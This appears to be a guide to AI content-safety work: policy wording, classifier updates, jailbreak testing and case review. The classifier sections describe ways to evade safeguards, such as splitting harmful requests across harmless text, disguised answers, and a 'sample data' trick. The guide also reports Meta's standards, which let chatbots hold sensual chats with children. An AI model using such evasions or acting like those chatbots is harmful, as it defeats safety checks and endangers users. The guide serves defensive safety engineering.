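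In the last four cases, the reviewers may understand the rule but disagree about what is safe, so better wording may not help much. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, OpenAI found that they agreed only 71–77% of the time. These raw percentages include agreement by chance. The corresponding kappa would be roughly 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians judged half the replies undesirable, and only 0.09 to 0.28 if they judged a fifth undesirable. A company can still choose one answer to treat users consistently, but it should record in the reference set that experts were divided. Otherwise engineers may spend weeks trying to make a classifier match a label that half the experts would reject.

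The pattern of disagreement matters as well as the score. If one reviewer had chosen "violates" in all 20 disputed cases, kappa would have been about 0.55, almost the same as before. But the likely explanation would then be that one reviewer is stricter than the other, and the team should ask both how they read the rule.

AI models can help find unclear policy wording before people spend days on it. *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, August 2023) describes a method in which policy experts label a small set of examples, and the model then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts study the differences and revise the policy. OpenAI wrote that this cut policy development from months to hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that a mistake by the model can be a sign that the policy is too vague.

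*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a variation called binocular labelling. The researchers wrote a policy and had a language model reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning. An AI labelling tool then applied both versions to the same texts. People read only the texts that received different labels, corrected the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall. By the same measure, the two reviewers of the self-harm rule would score only 0.67, because each confirmed 20 of the other's 30 violations. Binocular labelling saves a lot of reading, but a model can misunderstand both versions in the same way, so people should also check a sample of the matching labels.

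### How a rule changes

Reviewers are often the first to notice that a rule no longer fits. In its job advertisement for a *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being*, Anthropic asks analysts who handle violations to give the policy team detailed feedback on gaps they find in real cases. Policy teams may also revise a rule after a run of successful appeals, a new law, a new product feature or stress tests by outside experts.

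OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a revision prompted by risks that become visible only over time. A question may look innocent until the model connects it with something the user wrote an hour earlier or in another conversation. OpenAI updated its model policies and training, and introduced "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including suicide prevention specialists, advised on when to create the notes and how long the model should consider them.

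In OpenAI's tests of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model got 50% better at giving safe replies. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so outsiders can't tell how many unsafe replies remained. It also compared ordinary conversations with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. Any team that tightens a rule should also compare ordinary conversations with and without the change, to check for over-refusal.

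To change the rule on self-harm in fiction, the policy writer would consult clinicians about the harm and reviewers about whether they can apply the new wording quickly. Engineers need to say whether the classifier receives the whole conversation or only the latest message. If it receives only the latest message, it can't apply the last row of the table, however carefully the writer words that row. A red-teamer should try to write a forbidden passage that the new wording appears to allow.

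Old labels record decisions made under the old wording, so a classifier trained on them will keep enforcing a rule that the company has dropped. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling everything is often impractical, but a team can narrow the work by running a model over the old examples with both versions of the rule. Suppose the team has 2,000 labelled conversations and the new wording changes the model's decision on 150. Reviewers read those 150, plus 200 chosen at random from the other 1,850. If six of the 200 are mislabelled, that suggests about 55 errors among the 1,850, and the team has to decide whether to review more of them.

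Changing a rule, like changing a test, makes old and new figures hard to compare, as OpenAI acknowledges about its taxonomies. One remedy is to score the same month's sample under both versions of the rule. If the sample shows a third more violations under the new version, the increase comes from the new wording rather than from more misuse.

Reviewers may need a week to learn the new examples, and the model may keep writing passages that the new rule forbids until its next training run. The policy team should give each team the new rule's start date and a list of decisions that have changed. It should also tell reviewers not to punish users for accepting something the model readily offered under the old rule.

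### Classifiers that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that engineers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples, from which it infers the rule without access to the policy itself. If the policy team starts to allow named objects in fiction, someone has to correct the labels and retrain the classifier before it will apply the change.

A policy-reading classifier receives the written rule together with each conversation. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download and run. They return a decision and the reasoning behind it. A policy writer can change a sentence in the rule and have new decisions on the reference set within hours. OpenAI uses a similar tool, Safety Reasoner, internally. When the company launches a model, it often starts with stricter policies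 and adjusts them as it learns more about the actual risks.

This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. For subjects such as self-harm, Safety Reasoner therefore runs only on content that a fast classifier passes on, as in OpenAI's checks for cyberattacks.

The test results are respectable but not outstanding. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the two models scored 46.3% and 43.6% when applying several policies at once. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, scored 43.2%. An answer counted only if it was right under every policy, so these scores understate how well the models apply each policy. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would score about 48%. On an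 older public test of harmful content, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9%. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, so a company with a stable rule and plenty of labels has little reason to replace a classifier that works.

CoPE, short for Content Policy Evaluator, is a much smaller model that Chakrabarti and colleagues trained specifically to follow written rules. They gave it the same texts under contradictory policies. A passage might violate a strict policy and comply with a permissive one, so the model had to read the policy and couldn't rely on what harmful text usually looks like.

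On self-harm, CoPE had an F1 of 88%, the same as GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model from 2024. It did better than GPT-4o on hate speech, with 91% against 87%, and on harassment, with 73% against 30%. GPT-4o scored low on harassment because it caught only 17% of violations, although everything it flagged was a violation. CoPE's 73% on harassment was its worst result, and its developers don't know whether the subject is harder or their data were inconsistent.

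CoPE's developers created most of the test sets with their own labelling process, which may have favoured their model, and they tested it only in English. They also left out policies that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a statement is true, so the results are weak evidence of how CoPE would handle the rule on fake reviews. The results are more relevant to the self-harm rule, as long as its writer defines it only by what is visible in the text.

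In March 2026, OpenAI published six ready-made policies for products used by teenagers. According to *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), they cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. Developers can give them directly to gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model. Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, and everyone.ai advised on what to cover and on difficult cases.

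OpenAI calls the pack a starting point and says its own internal policies go further. It also says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because this takes knowledge of both the subject and AI. None of the six policies is specifically about self-harm, so a developer would have to check which self-harm cases they cover and write rules for the rest.

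### Work that moves from engineering to policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues describe their approach as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task. Policy writers can now change what a classifier does without asking an engineer to retrain it, but they also take on work that engineers used to do. They have to structure each policy for a model, test it and find out why it fails.

OpenAI's guide recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions for how the model should answer, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and examples. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 English words) worked best, although the model could handle about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies in one prompt reduced accuracy slightly. A policy writer used to one long document may therefore have to split it up and make sure the parts don't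 contradict each other.

Testing also becomes part of drafting. Each policy in OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* comes with labelled examples, which OpenAI tells developers to run before releasing any change to the wording. This is a regression test that a policy writer can use without knowing how to train a classifier. Its value depends on the examples, so the writer should add a few whenever reviewers find a new kind of mistake.

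The new arrangement also makes it harder to separate the head of policy's job of approving rules from the harm lead's job of choosing thresholds. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a documentation page on Mozilla.ai's site, notes that the model gives a verdict but no calibrated score, so there is no threshold to adjust. To catch more violations, someone has to change the rule's wording, which may also change its meaning. A workable division would let the harm lead edit the text as long as its meaning stays the same, but require the head of policy to approve any edit that moves an example from allowed to forbidden.

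Engineers still build the fast first filter, keep costs down, run the tests and restore the previous version when an edit goes wrong. They may also be tempted to rewrite a prompt themselves to make it more accurate. Palla and colleagues warn that machine-learning staff without policy training can change a rule's meaning this way. They also warn that policy writers may start to prefer rules that are easy for a model to apply. For example, a ban on every mention of a method would be easier to enforce than the self-harm rule above, but it would also block the recovery memoir.

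### When small changes in wording change decisions

Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's phrasing matters. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to sort 2,115 labelled texts into categories such as self-harm, hate and "not violating". The texts came from users' requests for playlists on a large music platform. The researchers varied the policy's punctuation, length or layout while keeping its meaning nearly the same. The model was most accurate with a structured version that had headings and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one.

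Two of the versions were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% with altered punctuation and 78.97% with more concise phrasing, yet they gave different answers on some of the same texts. A team that looks only at the overall score could easily miss this. In 1,000 cases, each version would make about 210 mistakes, so the two would disagree on about 420 cases if none of the mistakes overlapped. The real number was probably much lower, but in each of those cases a user would have received a different decision because of a change that the policy writer considered cosmetic.

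Accuracy rose on average when the researchers lengthened the policies with facts and examples, although the effect varied between categories. The wordy version, which did worse, had added words but no information. A writer should therefore be willing to add an example about wound care, but not a paragraph on how seriously the company takes self-harm.

Newer models may be more consistent than GPT-4o-mini, and a company can check by writing five versions of a rule that should mean the same thing, running them all on the reference set, and looking at the cases where the answers differ. Some differences will come from an ambiguity that the writer can fix. Others will show only that the model is unreliable on borderline cases, which should go to a person. The team needs to repeat the test when the underlying model changes, even if the policy hasn't. It also shouldn't rely too heavily on the model's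 explanations, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, doubt that better wording can solve the problem. A model receives a written policy alongside other instructions, and those from the company that built it normally take priority. The model may therefore follow only part of a deployer's rule, even if the rule is clear. They also argue that editing a prompt takes longer than it seems, since people still have to draft the change together and test it. In their view, AI models should only assist human decisions, because models can't take responsibility for those decisions and users need a way to appeal.

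That argument is convincing for bans, which can wait for a reviewer. It is harder to apply to replies, because nobody can read millions of conversations before the chatbot answers. A company can still let users challenge a blocked reply and have a person review a sample of those challenges each week.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters revealed the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training its AI products. According to the Reuters report, republished by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the standards permitted chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write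 a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent false claims about a living person if it added a disclaimer.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. He said Meta hadn't revised other passages Reuters had raised. The company declined to share the updated document. In his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US senator Ed Markey objected that Meta had used the guidelines internally and changed them only after Reuters got involved.

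Reuters didn't establish how the approvals worked, so it is unclear whether the approvers read these examples, misunderstood them or accepted them. The document was 200 pages long and several departments signed it, so each may have relied on the others to check it. The three lines of defence carry the same risk. Signing the whole document also makes nobody responsible for any particular example, even though contractors are most likely to follow the examples when a general rule leaves them unsure.

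If Stone was right that the passages contradicted Meta's policies, someone could have found the contradiction by labelling the examples using only the higher-level policy and comparing the answers. A child-safety specialist with the right to block any example involving a minor would have been a stronger check, but Reuters' list of approvers doesn't mention one.

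## Engineering: updating classifiers and model behaviour

A policy writer can settle what a rule means in an afternoon, but the product may keep applying the old meaning for weeks until engineers update it. If a classifier reads the written policy, they may only need to test and install the new text. But traffic usually passes first through faster classifiers that learned the rule from labelled examples. To update one of those, engineers have to collect new examples, retrain it and replace the live version without breaking anything else.

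### The update loop, step by step

A red-teamer might get fake restaurant reviews past the spam classifier by calling them "sample data". She gives the engineers about twenty variants of the trick. Because these are too few to show how real users ask, the engineers take a random sample of conversations from user traffic, add successful appeals and user complaints, and remove names and other identifying details before anyone reads them. They then choose a few thousand for reviewers to label under the current version of the rule.

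The engineers then train a new version on the old and new examples together. Training on only the new ones might make the classifier worse at catching ordinary spam. They also need plenty of honest requests for sample data, or the classifier will learn to treat the phrase itself as a violation. Learning accidental features of the training examples in this way is called overfitting.

Before release, the new version has to do at least as well as the old one on the reference set, pass the regression tests for earlier faults, and catch the variants of the trick that the engineers kept out of training. An overall score isn't enough, because it can hide poor results for particular groups. In November 2026 OpenAI published test results for a classifier that looks for previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias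 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A team should at least break its results down by language and by type of user, where it has the data.

In a shadow deployment, the new version scores every conversation alongside the live one, but only the live version's scores are acted on. This shows how the new version behaves on real traffic before it can affect anyone. Suppose the old version flags 3,000 conversations a day and the new one flags 4,200, with 2,700 in common. The engineers should read a sample of the 1,500 that only the new version flagged, to look for false alarms, and the 300 that only the old version flagged. If most of those 300 are real violations, the new version has lost some of the old one's ability to detect them.

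Test sets can't replace this step, because they predict live behaviour only roughly. OpenAI compared its models' rates of misbehaviour on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with the rates in its own products. The two were usually within a factor of about eleven. That is close for failures whose frequencies ranged over four orders of magnitude, but with the same margin of error, a forecast of 1,000 false alarms a day could mean anything from about 90 to 11,000.

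Engineers then release the new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. Crashes and sudden jumps in refusals are easy to spot in the first stage, but rare mistakes are much harder to spot. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, 1% of accounts produce about 100,000 of them, so an error that affects one conversation in 10,000 will appear about ten times a day and may go unnoticed.

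During the release, engineers watch the number of flags, the rate of successful appeals and any delay to replies. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the old version. They have to restore its threshold too, because a score of 0.7 may mean something different in each version. Rolling back also reopens any gap the update closed, so the engineers may need a temporary fix elsewhere while they find out what happened.

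Engineering teams use what they learn from one round of updates in the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document for its image generator, describes new training for the safety classifier to address feedback the company had collected.

### Choosing what to label

Labelling takes up much of the time and money in this loop, and most conversations aren't worth labelling. A random sample contains few violations, and the rest is mostly recipes, homework and code that the classifier already handles correctly.

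Active learning means labelling the examples that will improve the classifier most. In the simplest version, the current classifier scores a large pool of unlabelled conversations, and engineers pick those with scores near 0.5. Labels on these will move the boundary between allowed and forbidden, whereas a label on a conversation scored 0.02 or 0.98 will probably confirm what the classifier has already learned. The engineers then retrain the classifier and score the pool again before picking a new batch, because retraining changes which cases are difficult.

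OpenAI was using active learning before it launched ChatGPT. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation system that used it to capture rare events. The system also relied on category definitions, labelling instructions, checks on label quality and precautions against overfitting. These other steps matter because active learning deliberately sends reviewers the hardest cases, on which a vague rule will produce the most inconsistent labels. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes much the same process for a later moderation model, with expert labels, de-identified real data and some synthetic examples written to fill gaps.

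Google has applied the idea to unsafe advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* describes a process that can search hundreds of billions of examples for the ones most worth having an expert label. Needing less training data matters most when rules change. Google notes that, in the worst case, a new policy or a new kind of unsafe advertisement forces engineers to retrain on a completely new data set. A team can do that in days if it needs only a few hundred expert labels, but it will be tempted to keep the old classifier if it needs a hundred thousand.

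Choosing examples by uncertainty misses harmful requests that the classifier wrongly scores near zero. If it gives "sample data" requests a score of 0.02, they fall far below the uncertain middle of the range and won't be selected. Engineers have to find such cases through red-teamers, complaints, random samples or a search for conversations similar to a known failure.

OpenAI's newer method, LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), seems well suited to that kind of search. According to OpenAI's *Research and releases*, it combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns an embedding into a probability, and it takes very little compute to run. The name suggests a cycle in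 which the classifier selects conversations, the slower reasoning model labels them, and those labels improve the classifier for the next search. OpenAI presents LASER as a way to evaluate models and doesn't mention retraining, but a conversation that reveals a fault in an evaluation is usually also a good training example, as long as engineers don't use it for both.

### Why most flags can be wrong

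When violations are rare, even a good classifier can flag more allowed conversations than violations. Suppose a product has 10 million conversations a day and 0.1% of them violate the policy, which makes 10,000 violations and 9,990,000 allowed conversations. A classifier with a recall of 90% catches 9,000 of the violations. If its false positive rate, the share of allowed conversations that it flags by mistake, is 0.5%, it also flags 49,950 allowed conversations.

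precision = 9,000 / (9,000 + 49,950) ≈ 15%

The classifier wrongly flags only one in 200 allowed conversations, yet about five out of six of its flags are mistakes. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 17%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 26%. Precision is much lower for rarer harms. If one conversation in 100,000 violated the policy, as might be true of requests for help with a serious weapon, fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct.

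One remedy is to run a second, more careful check on only the content the first classifier flags. In the table below, the second check confirms 95% of the real violations it receives. The rows differ in how many false flags it clears and in how strict the first classifier is.

| Design | Violations caught | False flags left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 9,000 | 49,950 | 15% | 90% |
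| Second check clears 98% of false flags | 8,550 | 999 | 90% | 86% |
| Second check clears 80% of false flags | 8,550 | 9,990 | 46% | 86% |
| Lower first threshold; second check clears 98% | 9,310 | 9,990 | 48% | 93% |

A second check can greatly raise precision, but the system then misses another 450 violations a day. The second check helps more if the two stages make different mistakes. The first check has already wrongly flagged every harmless message that reaches the second, so these messages are harder to classify than ordinary conversations. A check that clears 98% of harmless messages in a general test might clear only 80% of these.

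In the last row, engineers lower the first threshold until the first classifier catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations. The second check then examines about 509,000 conversations a day instead of 59,000. Compared with the second row, the product catches 760 more violations and wrongly flags 8,991 more conversations, or about twelve for each extra violation caught.

Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on the harm and on what a flag does. For fake reviews, it probably isn't. For self-harm, it may be if a flag only adds an instruction to respond with care and perhaps mention a helpline, but it would be much too high if each flag led to a ban. So when the harm lead chooses a threshold, she and the engineers also have to agree on what a flag will do.

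Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, has noticed people keeping the default threshold of 0.50 without checking that it suits their task. A deployer that buys a classifier is especially likely to do this. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that published precision and recall figures help other organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. But precision depends on how common violations are, so a figure from one product can mislead the owner of another. The classifier above, whose flags were right 15% of the time, would be right about 65% of the time on a forum where 1% of posts broke the rule.

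### Evidence on layered classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed series of tests of this kind of system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes input and output classifiers that engineers train on synthetic examples. A language model generates the examples from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content. This method suits subjects such as chemical weapons, where real examples are scarce. When a new threat appears, engineers can amend the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect enough real ones from users.

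Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of live traffic. They also found that attackers could spread a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or get a disguised answer that a classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question. To improve the system, they first built a single classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together. They then built a two-stage version, in which a model about a third of the size screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the second stage.

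Paid testers attacked all three systems with eight forbidden questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as revealing a serious fault if it got answers to more than five of the questions and they scored each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The costs below are relative to the single classifier's.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious faults | Faults per million attempts | Approximate cost |
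|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 67 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 100 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 19 |

Reading the whole exchange seems to halve the rate of serious faults, but this estimate rests on only two faults found in the single classifier. If that classifier had been just as weak as the older system, testers would still have found two or fewer faults about one time in five. The two-stage result rests on more attempts, although Anthropic had changed the questions and the testers' rewards by then. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

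The two-stage version cost less than a fifth as much to run as the single classifier. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software cut the cost to a third by themselves, so more than half of the improvement came from routine upkeep. The small first stage still accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it had to read everything.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the main model has already computed. In the second stage, they combined a probe with a separate classifier. The final system used less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. When they ran the system silently on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be 5,000 flags, compared with 38,000 at the older system's rate. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks,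 no tester found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems that begin with probes. Probes take little compute to run, but engineers have to train new ones for each new model. The published results concern weapons, where the boundary between allowed and prohibited content is fairly sharp, so they provide little evidence of how well the same design would separate a recovery memoir from advice on self-harm.

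### How fast a fix can work

Even a strong classifier will eventually miss an attack, so it also matters how quickly engineers can repair it after the first successful one. *Rapid Response* (2024) tests whether engineers can block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. A language model first generates many variants of each example, a step the researchers call proliferation. Engineers then retrain a guard model, a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the chatbot, on these variants.

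On the researchers' benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of both attacks similar to those the guard had seen and less familiar ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. Proliferation was important to the result, which supports asking red-teamers for a general method and a set of variants instead of a single screenshot.

A company has to find the first examples of a jailbreak itself, though, whereas a benchmark supplies them. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may use it for months before any retraining begins. *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection among the problems that need more research. Fast repair is valuable because it shortens the life of each attack, but it doesn't prevent new ones. The UK AI Security Institute's testers kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had fixed earlier ones.

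### Where to fix a fault

Engineers can make a repair by retraining a classifier, editing the system prompt, adding an entry to a blocklist (a list of words, links or image hashes that the product rejects automatically), or changing the model itself through training. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Where | Time to take effect | Cost | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
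| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Little work, but every request then carries extra text | Can change replies on other subjects and raise over-refusal | Lasts until someone rewrites the prompt; doesn't reach deployers with their own |
| Blocklist | Minutes | Very low | Blocks innocent uses of the same words | Good for exact copies of known images; poor for wording that users can change |
| Classifier | Hours if it reads the policy; days or weeks if it needs retraining | Labels, tests and computing power for every conversation | False flags and slower replies | Often months, until users, attackers or the main model change |
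| Model training | Weeks or months | High at first, with little added to each reply | Can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change | Lasts as long as the model; the next one needs the training too |

Helpline numbers belong in the system prompt, where anyone can check them and replace outdated ones. A list of hashes can identify known abusive images. Detecting the "sample data" trick requires a classifier, because the wording varies and the decision depends on the rest of the conversation.

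If the fault is in how the model answers, only training is likely to fix it. A classifier can block a story that describes a method of self-harm, but it can't write a better one. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes a fix of this kind. OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide whether to comply or refuse, which worked badly for questions with both innocent and dangerous uses, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. It trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, and reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training the model to refuse. But the improvement came with a new model, and a company with an urgent fault can't always wait for one.

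The choice of classifier also affects speed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, a policy-reading model suits new or changing harms, complicated subjects, cases with too few examples to train on, and tasks where accuracy matters more than delay. A team could use one in the first weeks after a fault appears, then train a faster classifier on the labels it has collected. A general-purpose model may not do the job as well. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, gpt-oss-120b, a general model, scored 32.5% on the test of several policies at once, about 14 percentage points below the specialised model of the same size.

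Many faults should be fixed in more than one way. On the day of the red-teamer's report, an engineer might add a line to the system prompt telling the model to ask what a large batch of reviews is for. The retrained classifier might follow two weeks later, and the model team could add similar conversations to its next training run. The line in the prompt should have an expiry date. Otherwise it will probably still be there a year later, irritating programmers with the question, and nobody will know whether it is safe to remove.

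### Repairs at night and at weekends

Attacks and software failures can happen at any hour, but companies publish little about who repairs safety classifiers outside working hours. For other important software, engineers usually take turns being on call for a week, and a second engineer covers if the first doesn't answer.

Suppose the number of self-harm flags suddenly falls by 90%. Users may have changed what they talk about, but a broken classifier is much more likely. An engineer can check by sending the classifier a few stored messages that it should always flag. If it misses them, she can restart it or roll back to the previous version.

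While a classifier is down, the product can answer without the check or refuse to answer. The harm lead should decide in advance what it should do for each subject, so that an engineer woken in the night doesn't have to make that choice alone. For spam, the product can reasonably keep answering. For biological weapons, it should probably stop answering questions on the subject. For self-harm, refusing to answer could hurt someone, so the best fallback may be a cautious system prompt with a helpline number.

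These decisions belong in a runbook, a set of written instructions for known emergencies. It should list the changes the engineer may make alone, such as lowering a threshold, rolling back a classifier or adding a temporary blocklist entry, and whom she must wake for anything else. She shouldn't retrain a classifier overnight and release it untested.

A deployer's engineer has fewer options. She can edit her product's prompt and filters, but if the fault is in the provider's model, she needs a contact at the provider who is available at the same hour.

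### How neglect builds up

Safety systems can also deteriorate without any emergency. Engineers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts and postponed maintenance that make later work harder. In content safety, much of it starts with sensible temporary fixes. An old blocklist entry that mistakenly stops 0.01% of conversations would look harmless on its own, but twenty such entries, if they didn't overlap, would block about 20,000 of 10 million conversations a day.

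Retraining can also become difficult if the engineer who built the training software leaves, the labels follow an outdated rule, or the company retires the small model the classifier depends on. The live classifier still works, so nobody notices the problem until a new attack makes an update urgent. Launches make this worse because teams tend to put them ahead of maintenance, which usually has no deadline.

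Tests need the same care. Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* makes one role responsible for running tests at launches, reporting regressions, keeping tests current as policies and threats change, and maintaining the documentation. Assigning this work to someone is a good start, but the analyst still needs engineers' time to repair a classifier.

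A company can look for neglected controls before they fail. Every classifier, prompt instruction and blocklist entry should have a named owner and a date for its next review. Twice a year, an engineer who didn't build a given classifier could try to retrain it using only the written instructions. If she can't, the team won't be able to rely on those instructions during an attack. To test an old blocklist entry, the team can run it in shadow mode for a week, logging what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The team should first confirm that another control covers the same harm, and should leave hashes of known abuse images switched on. If the entry catches only legitimate users that week, the engineers can delete it.

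## Operations: reviewing cases, enforcing rules and calling the police

Classifiers can sort millions of conversations a day, but someone has to decide what to do about the ones they flag. Most of these decisions are routine, such as closing a spammer's account. A few concern people who may be about to hurt someone, and these cases arrive in the same queues as the spam.

### The path of a flagged case

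Suppose that over one evening a man asks a chatbot how to find a former colleague's new address, then when her office closes, and finally what sentence someone would get for putting her in hospital. He may be writing a thriller or intending to hurt her.

A fast classifier flags the last message. A slower model then reads the whole conversation, labels it as a possible threat to a real person and moves it to the front of the queue. This sorting by urgency is called triage. Other cases come from outside the company. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that designated organisations called trusted flaggers can report content, and that reviewers judge their reports by the same rules as everyone else's.

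Next, a reviewer reads the conversation. OpenAI gives its reviewers limited access to user information, inside secure systems and under confidentiality rules. The reviewer still needs to see the earlier messages in this case, because they are the main reason the last one is alarming. The reviewer has to decide both whether the man broke the usage policy and whether he may hurt someone. The answers can differ, because a user who keeps asking for extremely gory stories may break a rule without endangering anyone, and a user who mentions that he has bought a gun and that his brother will be sorry may be dangerous without requesting anything the policy forbids.

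If the man broke the policy, the reviewer chooses an enforcement action. OpenAI considers how serious the violation was, what the law requires and whether the user has broken the rules before. When it bans someone, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. In October 2026 it announced a milder step. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). This applies to adults as well as teenagers (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). A pause could give reviewers time to investigate before deciding on a ban.

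The man can appeal. A different reviewer should hear the appeal and form her own view before reading the first reviewer's reasons. In Britain, OpenAI aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within ten business days, although complex cases may take longer. A two-week wait is expensive for someone who runs a business on the product, though tolerable for someone who uses it for recipes.

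The possible threat to the colleague can't wait for an appeal, so the reviewer should pass it to a specialist within the hour. At OpenAI, only a small number of cases reach this stage, where investigators assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. If they conclude the danger is real, the company sends the police the relevant messages, whatever it knows about the user's identity and location, and the name of someone who can answer questions at any hour. The whole chat history would expose more of the man's private life and take the police longer to read.

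The table proposes a record for each step.

| Step | What the company should record | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated triage | Score, threshold, classifier version, subject and urgency | The reviewer; engineers get daily totals |
| Human review | Decision, policy version and a one-sentence reason | A senior reviewer who checks a sample |
| Enforcement | Action, dates and the explanation for the user | The user; the harm lead gets weekly totals |
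| Appeal | The user's argument, the new decision and why it differs | The user, the first reviewer and the policy team |
| Specialist escalation | Each person's recommendation, and the name and reasons of whoever decides | The senior operations manager on duty and legal |
| Referral | What the company disclosed, to whom and when, and any reply | The police or child-protection body; the head of operations |

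Dismissed cases need a record too, because a second flag a month later may change how reviewers interpret the first. But many of these records will contain suspicions about innocent people, so they should have an expiry date.

Cases involving child sexual abuse material usually go through fewer steps. If an uploaded image matches the hash of a known abuse image, reviewers have little left to judge, and the company reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that collects such reports and makes them available to police.

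### How many reviewers the queue needs

Suppose reviewers receive 3,000 cases a day and spend four minutes on each, which adds up to 200 hours of work. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift may have only five productive hours after breaks, training and meetings, so the company needs 40 reviewers each day. Each works five days out of seven, so covering the whole week takes 40 × 7/5 = 56 staff. If holidays and illness keep people away 10% of the time, the company has to employ 63.

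Now suppose only 36 reviewers turn up each day, a shortfall of 10%. They can decide 2,700 cases a day, which leaves 300 unread. After 30 days the backlog is 9,000 cases. If reviewers work in order of arrival, a new case then waits more than three days, and after 90 days the wait grows to ten days. Bringing the team back to 40 stops the backlog from growing but doesn't reduce it. To clear 9,000 cases in 30 days, the company would need 44 reviewers on shift each day.

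A rule change can do almost as much damage as losing staff. If the policy team adds a question that takes 24 seconds to answer, each case takes 10% longer, and a team that was just keeping up falls behind. Operations managers should therefore measure how long a new rule takes to apply to real cases before it takes effect.

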